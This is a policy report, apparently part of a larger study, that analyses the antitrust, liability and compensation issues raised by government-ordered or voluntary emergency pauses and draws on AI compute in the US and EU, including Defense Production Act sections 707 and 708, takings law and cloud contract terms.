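Rival companies that share capacity figures or agree to stop work can break competition law, even when their motive is safety. An emergency compute scheme would involve both. In the US, companies can get a defence against competition claims by signing a government-sponsored voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. FEMA set up such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic, but doing so took months. No such agreement appears to exist for AI compute.

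### The American and European rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Anyone who wins a private lawsuit under the Act can collect three times their losses.

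The EU's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined how it applies to 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies. Article 101 covers informal understandings as well as contracts, and companies can break it with an agreement they never carry out. It treats price fixing, output limits and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about a competitor's plans as harmful by their nature, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that they did damage. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the first half of 2026, the maximum would be about $3.3 billion.

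Companies can escape the ban if their agreement meets all four conditions in Article 101(3):

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the benefit doesn't require.
- It doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The companies have to prove all this themselves. Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully structured cooperation on AI safety shouldn't raise serious problems. Of their 14 cases, the closest to a pause is the Assist Clause, OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI.

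### Government orders and government encouragement

A company that obeys a priority-rated order or a lawful shutdown order isn't making an agreement with its rivals. If the official sends each provider a separate order that cites the legal power behind it, competition law should rarely be an obstacle. Article 101 likewise doesn't apply when a national law leaves companies no choice.

Encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions because Congress had never authorised officials to approve such a scheme informally. No statute authorises the White House Accord of September 2026 either, so it probably wouldn't protect companies that used it to coordinate a pause.

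### Four things an emergency scheme might ask rivals to do

| Act | Riskier version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting spare capacity | Providers see each other's current figures | Each provider reports to an independent coordinator, who keeps the figures secret |
| Agreeing a common emergency price | Providers settle the price among themselves | The buyer negotiates with each provider separately |
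| Jointly refusing compute to one developer | Rivals cut off all its work, with no end date | A public body orders each provider to suspend one workload for a fixed time |
| Pausing together | Developers vote on when to stop and discuss release dates | An auditor warns each developer, which decides for itself |

Reporting capacity is the easiest of these to defend, but using a coordinator doesn't remove the legal risk. Two US appeals courts recently considered pricing software shared by competing firms. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled the firms' non-public information. In February 2026 Britain's competition authority began investigating whether large hotel chains had shared information through a common data supplier, which is the role a compute registry would have among AI firms.

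The registry designs described earlier would hide each provider's entry, but a total can still reveal it. In the earlier example, the emergency team could use 22,800 chips, of which Provider A supplied 19,000. If the coordinator announced the total, A could subtract its own share and learn that the others had 3,800. A knows that B's chips can't run the program, so it could infer that all 3,800 belong to C. The coordinator should therefore tell each provider only what that provider has to release.

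Agreeing on a common price carries the greatest legal risk, and keeping the price low is not a defense. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors had agreed on maximum fees and said this kept costs down, but the Supreme Court held that they had fixed prices illegally. Providers that jointly promised to charge emergency teams no more than $2.50 per GPU-hour could be breaking the law in the same way.

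The damages for a price that was too high could also be large. Suppose the agreement raised the price by 50 cents per GPU-hour, and an agency rented 30,000 GPUs for two weeks. The agency would overpay by about $5 million and could claim three times that, or $15 million. A contract could avoid the problem by using each provider's own average price over the previous three months, so that the providers wouldn't need to discuss prices with each other.

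Lawyers call a joint refusal to supply a group boycott. The Supreme Court considered one in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), where dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The designers said they were fighting wrongdoing, but the Court did not accept that private companies could enforce their own rules in this way. Providers that cut off a dangerous developer would probably make a similar argument, and some of them would be the developer's competitors.

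This is a problem for the scheme suggested earlier, in which an independent administrator confirms a suspension and every provider then applies it, because the providers would have agreed in advance to refuse the same customer. The legal risk would be lower if each developer had accepted the rules in its own rental contract and the order covered only one workload for a few days. Legal authority behind the order would reduce the risk further.

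A joint pause can look like an agreement to limit output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a plaintiff could describe a joint slowdown that way, or as an agreement to slow innovation. The guide adds that existing protection for joint research ventures is only partial. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the venture has notified the government.

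Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust experts, suggest several precautions for their coordinated pausing scheme. Developers could each promise to pause without discussing it with one another. When they warn others about a dangerous capability, they could leave out their own plans, or have an auditor pass on the warning. They should also avoid punishing companies that don't take part.

The auditor would keep secrets from leaking between developers, but might not prevent a finding of conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named them all. Even without proof that the distributors had talked to each other, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy, because each knew the plan needed the others to take part. An auditor that signed identical pausing contracts with every leading developer would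 create a somewhat similar arrangement.

Alaga and Schuett also warn that US courts may not accept public benefit as a defence. The main precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to weigh safety against competition. Companies defending a pause would have to show that it helped competition, for example by making possible a market that customers would otherwise avoid. That argument is easier to make for a three-day halt to a model that is attacking hospitals than for an agreement to develop all models more slowly.

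European law makes slightly more allowance for safety benefits, but the fourth condition of Article 101(3) is hard to meet if every leading developer stops. Compensation could also be a problem. Hua and Belfield list paying a competitor to delay a product among the agreements that are harmful by nature. If paused developers are paid, the money shouldn't come directly from the rivals that benefit from the delay.

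### The 2026 lawsuit and the official response

A court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this made subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the chief executives' public support for Dario Amodei's essay on 12 September and on the employees' statement in July.

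Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The case looks fairly weak on this evidence, because publicly supporting an essay is very different from agreeing on a slower pace. But if a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of private conversations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

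Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane said OpenAI didn't need one to talk about safety. But AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

US officials have mostly been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety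 Collaboration And Antitrust*.

Woodward also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. A 2015 law went further and exempted such sharing. Providers could rely on these to warn each other about an AI system that was breaking into hospital networks, but probably not to compare spare GPUs. Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace of development, output or release dates. Congress has extended the 2015 law only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

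Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption for AI. It would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, says lawmakers have added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Congress had not finished that bill as of late October, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). As described, the exemption covers sharing information about dangers. That information would help a coordinator decide whether to order a pause, but the pause itself would not be exempt.

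General guidance is also missing, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The blogger aicentral reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 but had published nothing by July. One research group suggested that the new guidelines protect research collaborations with up to 25% of a market. A scheme that included the largest US cloud companies would easily exceed that share.

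For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI companies slowing down together. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber chose the panel, so the panelists' views may not represent the profession, but they are close to what officials have said.

### A voluntary agreement under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competing companies work together under government supervision. The process has several steps, which FEMA followed in 2020 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies.

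First, the agreement needs a government sponsor, as FEMA was for the COVID-19 agreement. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, must find that conditions may directly threaten national defense or its preparedness programmes. Before consulting companies, the official must speak to the attorney general and the FTC chair, and get the attorney general's approval.

The sponsor then drafts the agreement in meetings that Justice Department and FTC representatives attend. It normally has to announce each meeting at least seven days ahead, let interested people attend and keep a full transcript. FEMA held its public meeting online on 21 May 2020. The sponsor can close a meeting to protect confidential information, and would often need to do so for a compute scheme.

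The sponsor then certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, must also find in writing that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. FEMA's agreement took effect on 17 August, 88 days after the public meeting.

The agreement set general rules and left the practical work to separate plans of action. The first plan, for masks and other protective equipment, followed in December. Companies were to send commercially sensitive figures to FEMA, which would combine or anonymise them where possible before sharing them. The same method would suit a compute registry, though combining figures from only three providers might not hide much about each one.

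The attorney general and the FTC chair must monitor an agreement while it is in force, and the companies must keep records for them to inspect. An agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

In return, the companies get a defence against federal antitrust claims and similar state ones. A company must show that it followed the rules and acted within the scope of the approved agreement. If a plan allowed providers to suspend one named workload and they cut off everything the developer ran, the defence wouldn't protect them. The defence also fails if the other side proves that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. Section 708 also offers a defence to some breach-of-contract claims, which matters for tenants who lose their machines.

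These steps took FEMA far too long to be of use in a three-day attack, so a compute agreement would have to be in place beforehand. Section 708 allows such standing agreements. Under one of them, the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, US shipping companies promise space on their vessels to the military and release it in stages as a crisis grows. A compute agreement could also release capacity in stages, starting with the discounted capacity that providers may already interrupt. Section 708 is less certain to cover a joint pause, because the government has used it mainly to increase or direct supplies.

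Section 708 is permanent, but most of the Act's other powers, including priority-rated orders, are temporary. Congress extended them to January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and then to 30 September (Congressional Research Service, 2026 update).

It is less clear whether the temporary parts of the Defense Production Act remained in force after September. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that a stopgap law extended various expiring powers to 11 December, but doesn't say whether the Act's were among them. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that President Trump used the Act's financing powers on 22 October, so the temporary parts were probably still in force then. If they lapse in December, companies could still sign a section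 708 agreement, but an agency would lose the power to put its orders first.

### Asking in advance

Companies that want a quicker answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. The EU has no ordinary procedure for approving an agreement beforehand, so companies assess their own agreement against Article 101(3), and the Commission or a court checks their reasoning if somebody objects.

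| | US business review letter | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Justice Department, before the companies act | The companies, then the Commission or a court if challenged |
| Legal effect | States the department's current intentions | Makes the agreement lawful if it meets all four conditions |
| Private lawsuits | Can still go ahead | Fail if the court accepts the exemption |
| Main weakness | The department can change its mind | The companies may find out years later that they were wrong |

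US and EU authorities both moved quickly during the pandemic. In March 2020 the US agencies promised to answer COVID-19 requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. On 4 April the Justice Department cleared five medical distributors to work with FEMA, more than four months before FEMA's section 708 agreement took effect. On 8 April the European Commission sent a comfort letter, an informal assurance, to a group of medicine manufacturers that wanted to prevent hospital shortages.

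Companies in a compute scheme should probably request a review letter first and work on a section 708 agreement while they wait. Neither would bind the EU, so if the scheme could move or stop work at a Dutch data centre, its members would still need to satisfy Article 101 or ask the Commission for a separate assurance.

### Helping the largest companies, and watching their rivals

A lawful scheme could still make the biggest companies more powerful. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's proposal because "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has a stake in the rules, but Ferguson also worried about barriers to entry, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers share this concern.

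Technical requirements could unintentionally keep small providers out. Suppose the scheme accepts only providers that can release 5,000 GPUs within an hour. If 95% of a provider's GPUs work and it can clear 20% of those, it needs over 26,000 GPUs to qualify. Large companies would then receive any payments for standing ready, along with the government's trust and future contracts. The coordinator could accept smaller offers and combine them, since many emergency tasks split easily into pieces. It should also publish its entry requirements and let an outsider hear appeals.

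Some developers already depend heavily on one provider. In October 2025, customers sued Microsoft, claiming that its exclusive cloud contract with OpenAI had restricted the computing available for ChatGPT and raised prices. According to cash.ch's *Klage*, they argued that the contract still threatened OpenAI even after Microsoft had loosened it. An emergency scheme that let a provider decide when to take back machines from a rival would add to that power.

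In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026) takes a more favourable view, arguing that these relationships are most likely an efficient division of labour in which large platforms supply money and computing while developers build models. He may well be right about ordinary contracts, but in an emergency the developer can't shop around, and the provider may have unusual access to its work.

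Tech Policy Press' *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies* raises the concern that partnerships with AI start-ups give large firms "privileged first-mover insight into forthcoming innovations". A provider can already learn a little from a tenant's power use and network traffic. During a pause, it might also have to identify individual jobs, save their checkpoints and hear why the tenant thinks some deserve protection. This information could reveal when a rival's next model will be ready, and a stolen checkpoint could reveal much more.

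The tenant can reduce this risk by encrypting its checkpoints with keys the provider doesn't hold. It can also explain its priorities to the coordinator, so the provider receives only a job number and an instruction. A separate emergency team at the provider should handle these orders and share nothing with the staff who build or sell the provider's own models. Logs would let an auditor check afterwards who had looked at what.

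## Who pays and who is liable

When an emergency order takes or stops AI compute, whoever suffers the loss first will probably bear most of it. Standard cloud contracts excuse a provider that a government has ordered to stop, and they limit what it owes in other cases. In the US, section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company from damages when it obeys an order under that Act, but doesn't require the government to pay anyone. The American shutdown bill has no compensation rules, and the British clauses had very narrow ones.

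### From the hospital to the authority

A draw or a pause can cause four main kinds of loss.

| Loss | Who bears it first | Who might owe them money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | The tenant if rent continues, the provider if it stops | The authority that gave the order | It never promised to pay |
| Missed service commitments | The tenant's customers | The tenant, then the provider | Contracts offer only small credits |
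| Delayed training | The tenant | The provider or the authority | Contracts exclude lost profits |
| Harm to people cut off | Patients and other users | The hospital, its software supplier or the developer | It is hard to prove who caused the harm |

Suppose a hospital pays a software company $5,000 a month for a tool that sorts test results by urgency. The software company pays a developer $1,000 a month for the model behind the tool, and the developer rents chips from a provider. A two-week pause forces the hospital to spend $200,000 on extra staff.

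Business contracts often cap damages at a year's fees. The hospital could recover at most $60,000 from the software company, which could recover at most $12,000 from the developer. The hospital would bear at least $140,000 of the loss, and the software company would bear $48,000. These figures are invented, but caps generally get smaller towards the start of the supply chain, because each company pays its supplier only part of what it charges its own customers. The developer could try to recover its $12,000 from the provider, and the provider from the authority, but both claims would face the obstacles described below.

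A patient harmed by a late test result hasn't signed any of these contracts, so the caps don't limit the patient's claim. But the patient would have to show who was responsible. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026), the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says causation is already complicated when an AI system does harm, because the model, the data and the company's oversight all interact. A pause would add an official's decision to these factors. The hospital might be the easiest target, since a court could reasonably ask why it had no backup.

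Suing the US government for negligence would be very difficult. Federal law makes it immune from claims over officials' policy judgments, and deciding whether to halt a dangerous model would almost certainly count as one. Insurance may not help much either, because business-interruption policies often require physical damage and some cyber policies exclude losses from government action.

### What cloud contracts do with an interruption

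Cloud companies usually compensate customers for downtime with service credits, which are discounts on the bill. AWS promises in its standard terms that a single rented machine will be available at least 99.5% of the month. If availability falls below that, the customer gets a credit for 10% of the machine's monthly charge. The credit rises to 30% if availability falls below 99%, and to the whole charge if it falls below 95%.

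If a pause kept a machine off for 14 days of a 30-day month, the machine would be available only 53% of the time, and AWS would credit the customer for the full month's charge. But AWS doesn't give credits for downtime caused by events outside its reasonable control, so the customer might get nothing, depending on why the pause happened.

Force majeure clauses excuse a company from performing a contract during events outside its control. AWS's standard clause includes government orders, and Microsoft excludes government action from its service commitments. Even when no such exclusion applies, AWS and Google generally cap damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits, which would be most of the cost of a delayed model.

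A voluntary pause is different because the provider chose to take part. A provider that stopped a tenant under an industry agreement would struggle to claim that the pause was outside its control, unless the tenant's contract also allowed it. The table shows the likely results under standard terms, though the largest developers' contracts may differ.

| Reason for the interruption | Service credit | Does the tenant still owe rent? | Damages from the provider |
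|---|---|---|---|
| A government orders the provider to stop | Usually none | Depends on the contract | Usually none |
| The provider joins a voluntary pause | Yes, unless the contract allows the pause | Usually, less the credit | Possible, up to the cap |
| The provider suspends a tenant that broke its rules | None | Usually | None, if the suspension was justified |
| A government orders the developer to stop | None | Yes | None |

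The last row matters most for the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, because the Act's orders would go to the company operating the model. The provider would have kept its side of the contract, since its machines would still be available. Force majeure clauses commonly leave the duty to pay in place, so the company operating the model would owe full rent for chips it had to leave idle.

Bhargava says some companies already ask their AI suppliers for contract terms that let them stop a system. These terms could also set out whether fees continue during an emergency pause, how much notice customers get and who pays for a backup.

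### The shield in section 707

A provider that obeys a priority-rated order may have to break its contract with a tenant. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, provides that nobody is liable for damages or penalties "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act. The protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid, so the provider can hand over the chips before any legal dispute about the order is settled.

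This kind of protection helped the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, which delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War because it prioritized military work. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned an award of about $24.5 million to the airline. The court accepted that informal government requests, backed by the power to issue formal orders, could excuse the delay. A cloud company would still be wise to ask for the order in writing.

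The shield covers only orders under the Defense Production Act, so it wouldn't apply to a shutdown under H.R. 9917, which would amend a different law. It also protects the provider only for what the order requires. If an agency ordered 30,000 GPUs and the provider took 40,000 from tenants, those on the extra 10,000 could argue that the order didn't require their loss. Section 707 also bars the provider from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, so it can't simply add its tenants' losses to the government's bill.

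The shield also does not entitle the company to repayment. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make the government repay two chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under Defense Production Act contracts. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their illnesses had sued its manufacturers, which settled for $180 million. The two companies together paid almost $22 million of that, and spent over $9 million more on their legal defence.

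Thompson, one of the companies, argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover its losses by forcing it to produce the herbicide. The Court found no such promise in section 707 or in the circumstances. It also pointed to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from committing money that Congress hasn't provided. A compute provider that wants the government to cover lawsuits should therefore get that promise in writing from an agency with legal authority to make it. *Federal Government Indemnification of Government Contractors* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 1988) lists several laws that allow such promises, including one for defence contracts and one for nuclear energy.

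*Hercules* also left open whether section 707 protects companies from claims by injured members of the public. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued that it protects them only from customers whose orders they delay or displace. The appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds. Under the Department's reading, a displaced tenant couldn't win damages from the provider, but an injured patient might.

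Section 707 has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service, unlike the power to issue priority-rated orders. That power almost certainly runs until 11 December 2026, because the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives that date and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap funding bill became law in early September.

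A pending bill would extend the power to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). After a cyberattack, the president would probably have to declare an emergency before the government could issue an order, and a provider that gave up chips before receiving one would be taking a legal risk.

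### When an order becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts are much more likely to find a taking when the government uses the property itself than when it orders the owner to stop using it. A company therefore has a stronger claim to compensation if the government draws on its compute than if it orders a pause.

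In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), a mine owner won compensation after the government took over its coal mine to prevent a strike. A compute provider could cite this precedent to seek compensation if officials took control of its cluster for emergency use without paying. It would rarely need to do so after a priority-rated order, because the agency would be buying the compute.

*United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) is a closer precedent for a pause. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The owners' claim for compensation failed because the government had not occupied or used the mines. The length of a pause also matters, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An owner would find it hard to win compensation for chips left idle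 for two weeks.

Tenants are usually in a weaker position than owners. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract, and owed the customer nothing. A developer that only bought cloud services might lose a claim for compensation for the same reason.

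A developer that leased a whole cluster might do better. General Motors won compensation in 1945 after the government took over part of a warehouse the company was leasing, because a lease is itself property. Whether a compute agreement counts as a lease would depend on its wording and how much control the developer had. Any payment could also come very late, as the gold mine owners waited 16 years for a decision, which denied them compensation.

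### What European law and the shutdown bills provide

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act deals with payment more directly. A company that accepts a priority request should receive a fair and reasonable price. It isn't liable for breaking another contract if the breach was strictly necessary to fill the request and the company didn't accept simply to escape an earlier commitment. Because these requests cover goods, a cloud company would probably have to rely instead on national law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires fair compensation when a state deprives someone of property.

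The draft of H.R. 9917 before the U.S. Congress provides no compensation, no promise to cover lawsuits and no liability shield. The warning it requires for users would help a hospital switch to a backup, but the draft doesn't specify who pays for the backup. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so Congress has time to add rules on payment and liability.

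Alex Sobel's British clause, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, had a similar gap. The High Court's power to award compensation didn't expressly cover the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed at once had no express right to ask for compensation. The clause also gave the "operator or provider" the right to apply, so a tenant or hospital would have needed another legal route.

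### Two weeks of SpaceX rent

SpaceX's agreement with Anthropic gives a sense of the amounts involved. The Next Web puts the published rent at $1.25 billion a month. For 14 days of a 30-day month, that is:

$1.25 billion × 14 ÷ 30 = $0.58 billion

Suppose an order stops all work on these machines for two weeks. The terms that would decide who pays don't appear to be public, so the table shows the possible results.

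| Arrangement | Anthropic | SpaceX | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent continues | Pays $0.58 billion for idle machines | Loses no rent | Pays nothing |
| Rent stops | Pays nothing | Loses $0.58 billion | Pays nothing |
| Government reimburses the rent | Made whole for rent it paid | Made whole for rent it lost | Pays $0.58 billion |

Switching off Colossus 1 for two weeks would save SpaceX little on electricity. At 300 megawatts, it would use roughly 100,000 megawatt-hours in that time, which would cost about $6 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. Most of the cost of Colossus 1 is in chips and buildings that are already paid for.

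The $0.58 billion excludes lost sales, harm to users and any delay to Anthropic's research. Anthropic planned to use this capacity mainly for subscribers, who might demand refunds or cancel after the machines came back.

In a draw, the government might pay SpaceX for using the machines. If Anthropic also kept paying rent, SpaceX would collect twice for the same two weeks. The contract should therefore reduce the tenant's rent by whatever the government pays the provider.

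### Who gains from waiting

Full compensation would be fairest to companies that had nothing to do with the emergency, but it could make officials hesitate to order a pause. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing $20 billion in damage over the next two weeks, and a pause costing $0.58 billion would prevent it. The expected damage is $2 billion, so officials should order the pause. It would be worth ordering even if the chance were only 3%.

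An agency that had to pay the $0.58 billion from its own budget might see this differently. If it owed nothing to the victims of a late pause, it would save money by waiting, whatever the odds. A central emergency fund would reduce this problem by keeping the cost out of the deciding agency's budget.

If providers receive no compensation, officials can order a pause cheaply, but providers have more reason to fight the order, understate the capacity they could release, or move important work abroad. Developers might also delay reporting an incident if the report could lead to a shutdown they would have to pay for.

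Governments face a similar problem with animal disease. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it has destroyed to control avian flu, but not for birds that have already died of it. Farmers therefore gain from reporting an outbreak early. The department doesn't cover the income they lose while their barns are empty, so they still have a reason to prevent the disease. A compute scheme could likewise cover direct costs such as rent but not lost profits, and pay less or nothing to a developer whose carelessness caused the emergency.

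Liability can also distort a provider's decision about when to pause. If a provider must pay damages for a mistaken pause but owes nothing for a late one, its lawyers will probably tell it to wait for more evidence. A better rule would protect a short pause ordered in good faith and on reasonable evidence, but leave the provider liable if it ignored a clear warning. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has a similar rule for approved voluntary agreements. It gives companies a defence to breach-of-contract claims over action taken mainly to carry out the agreement in an emergency, but they must still limit the other side's losses as far as they can.

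A liability shield could make companies complacent if it only required them to follow a checklist. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the rules require. He was criticising the whole bill, but his point also applies to liability. Protection should depend partly on whether the provider had tested its shutdown process and fixed the faults it found.

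### Paying for capacity in advance

The government could avoid many of these disputes by paying providers to stand ready. A standby contract would set a regular fee for the promised capacity, a price for using it and a penalty for failing to deliver. Electricity companies already pay some large customers to be ready to cut their power use on request.

Keeping machines idle all year would be expensive. At the assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPUs would cost:

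10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.50 = $219 million a year

Buying the right to interrupt machines that tenants are using would be much cheaper. If that right cost 10% of the normal price, the government would pay about $22 million a year, plus $8.4 million for each two-week draw. The 10% is a guess, and tenants with urgent training runs might want far more.

Much of the fee should go to tenants as a discount for agreeing to be interrupted, as with AWS Spot. Because they had agreed, an emergency draw on the compute wouldn't break their contracts. Providers should receive the full fee only if they pass unannounced tests.

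Standby contracts also fit the rules on public spending. After *Hercules*, a company can't count on an open-ended promise that an official makes during a crisis, but Congress can approve a fixed annual fee in advance. However, the government would pay that fee even if no emergency ever came, so the contracts would be an easy target for budget cuts.

They are less suitable for a pause, because the government would be paying a developer to stop its own dangerous system. Alternatively, all large developers could pay into a fund that would compensate unrelated tenants and hospitals quickly, then recover the money from the developer at fault. The American nuclear industry has a version of this. Reactor operators carry their own insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.
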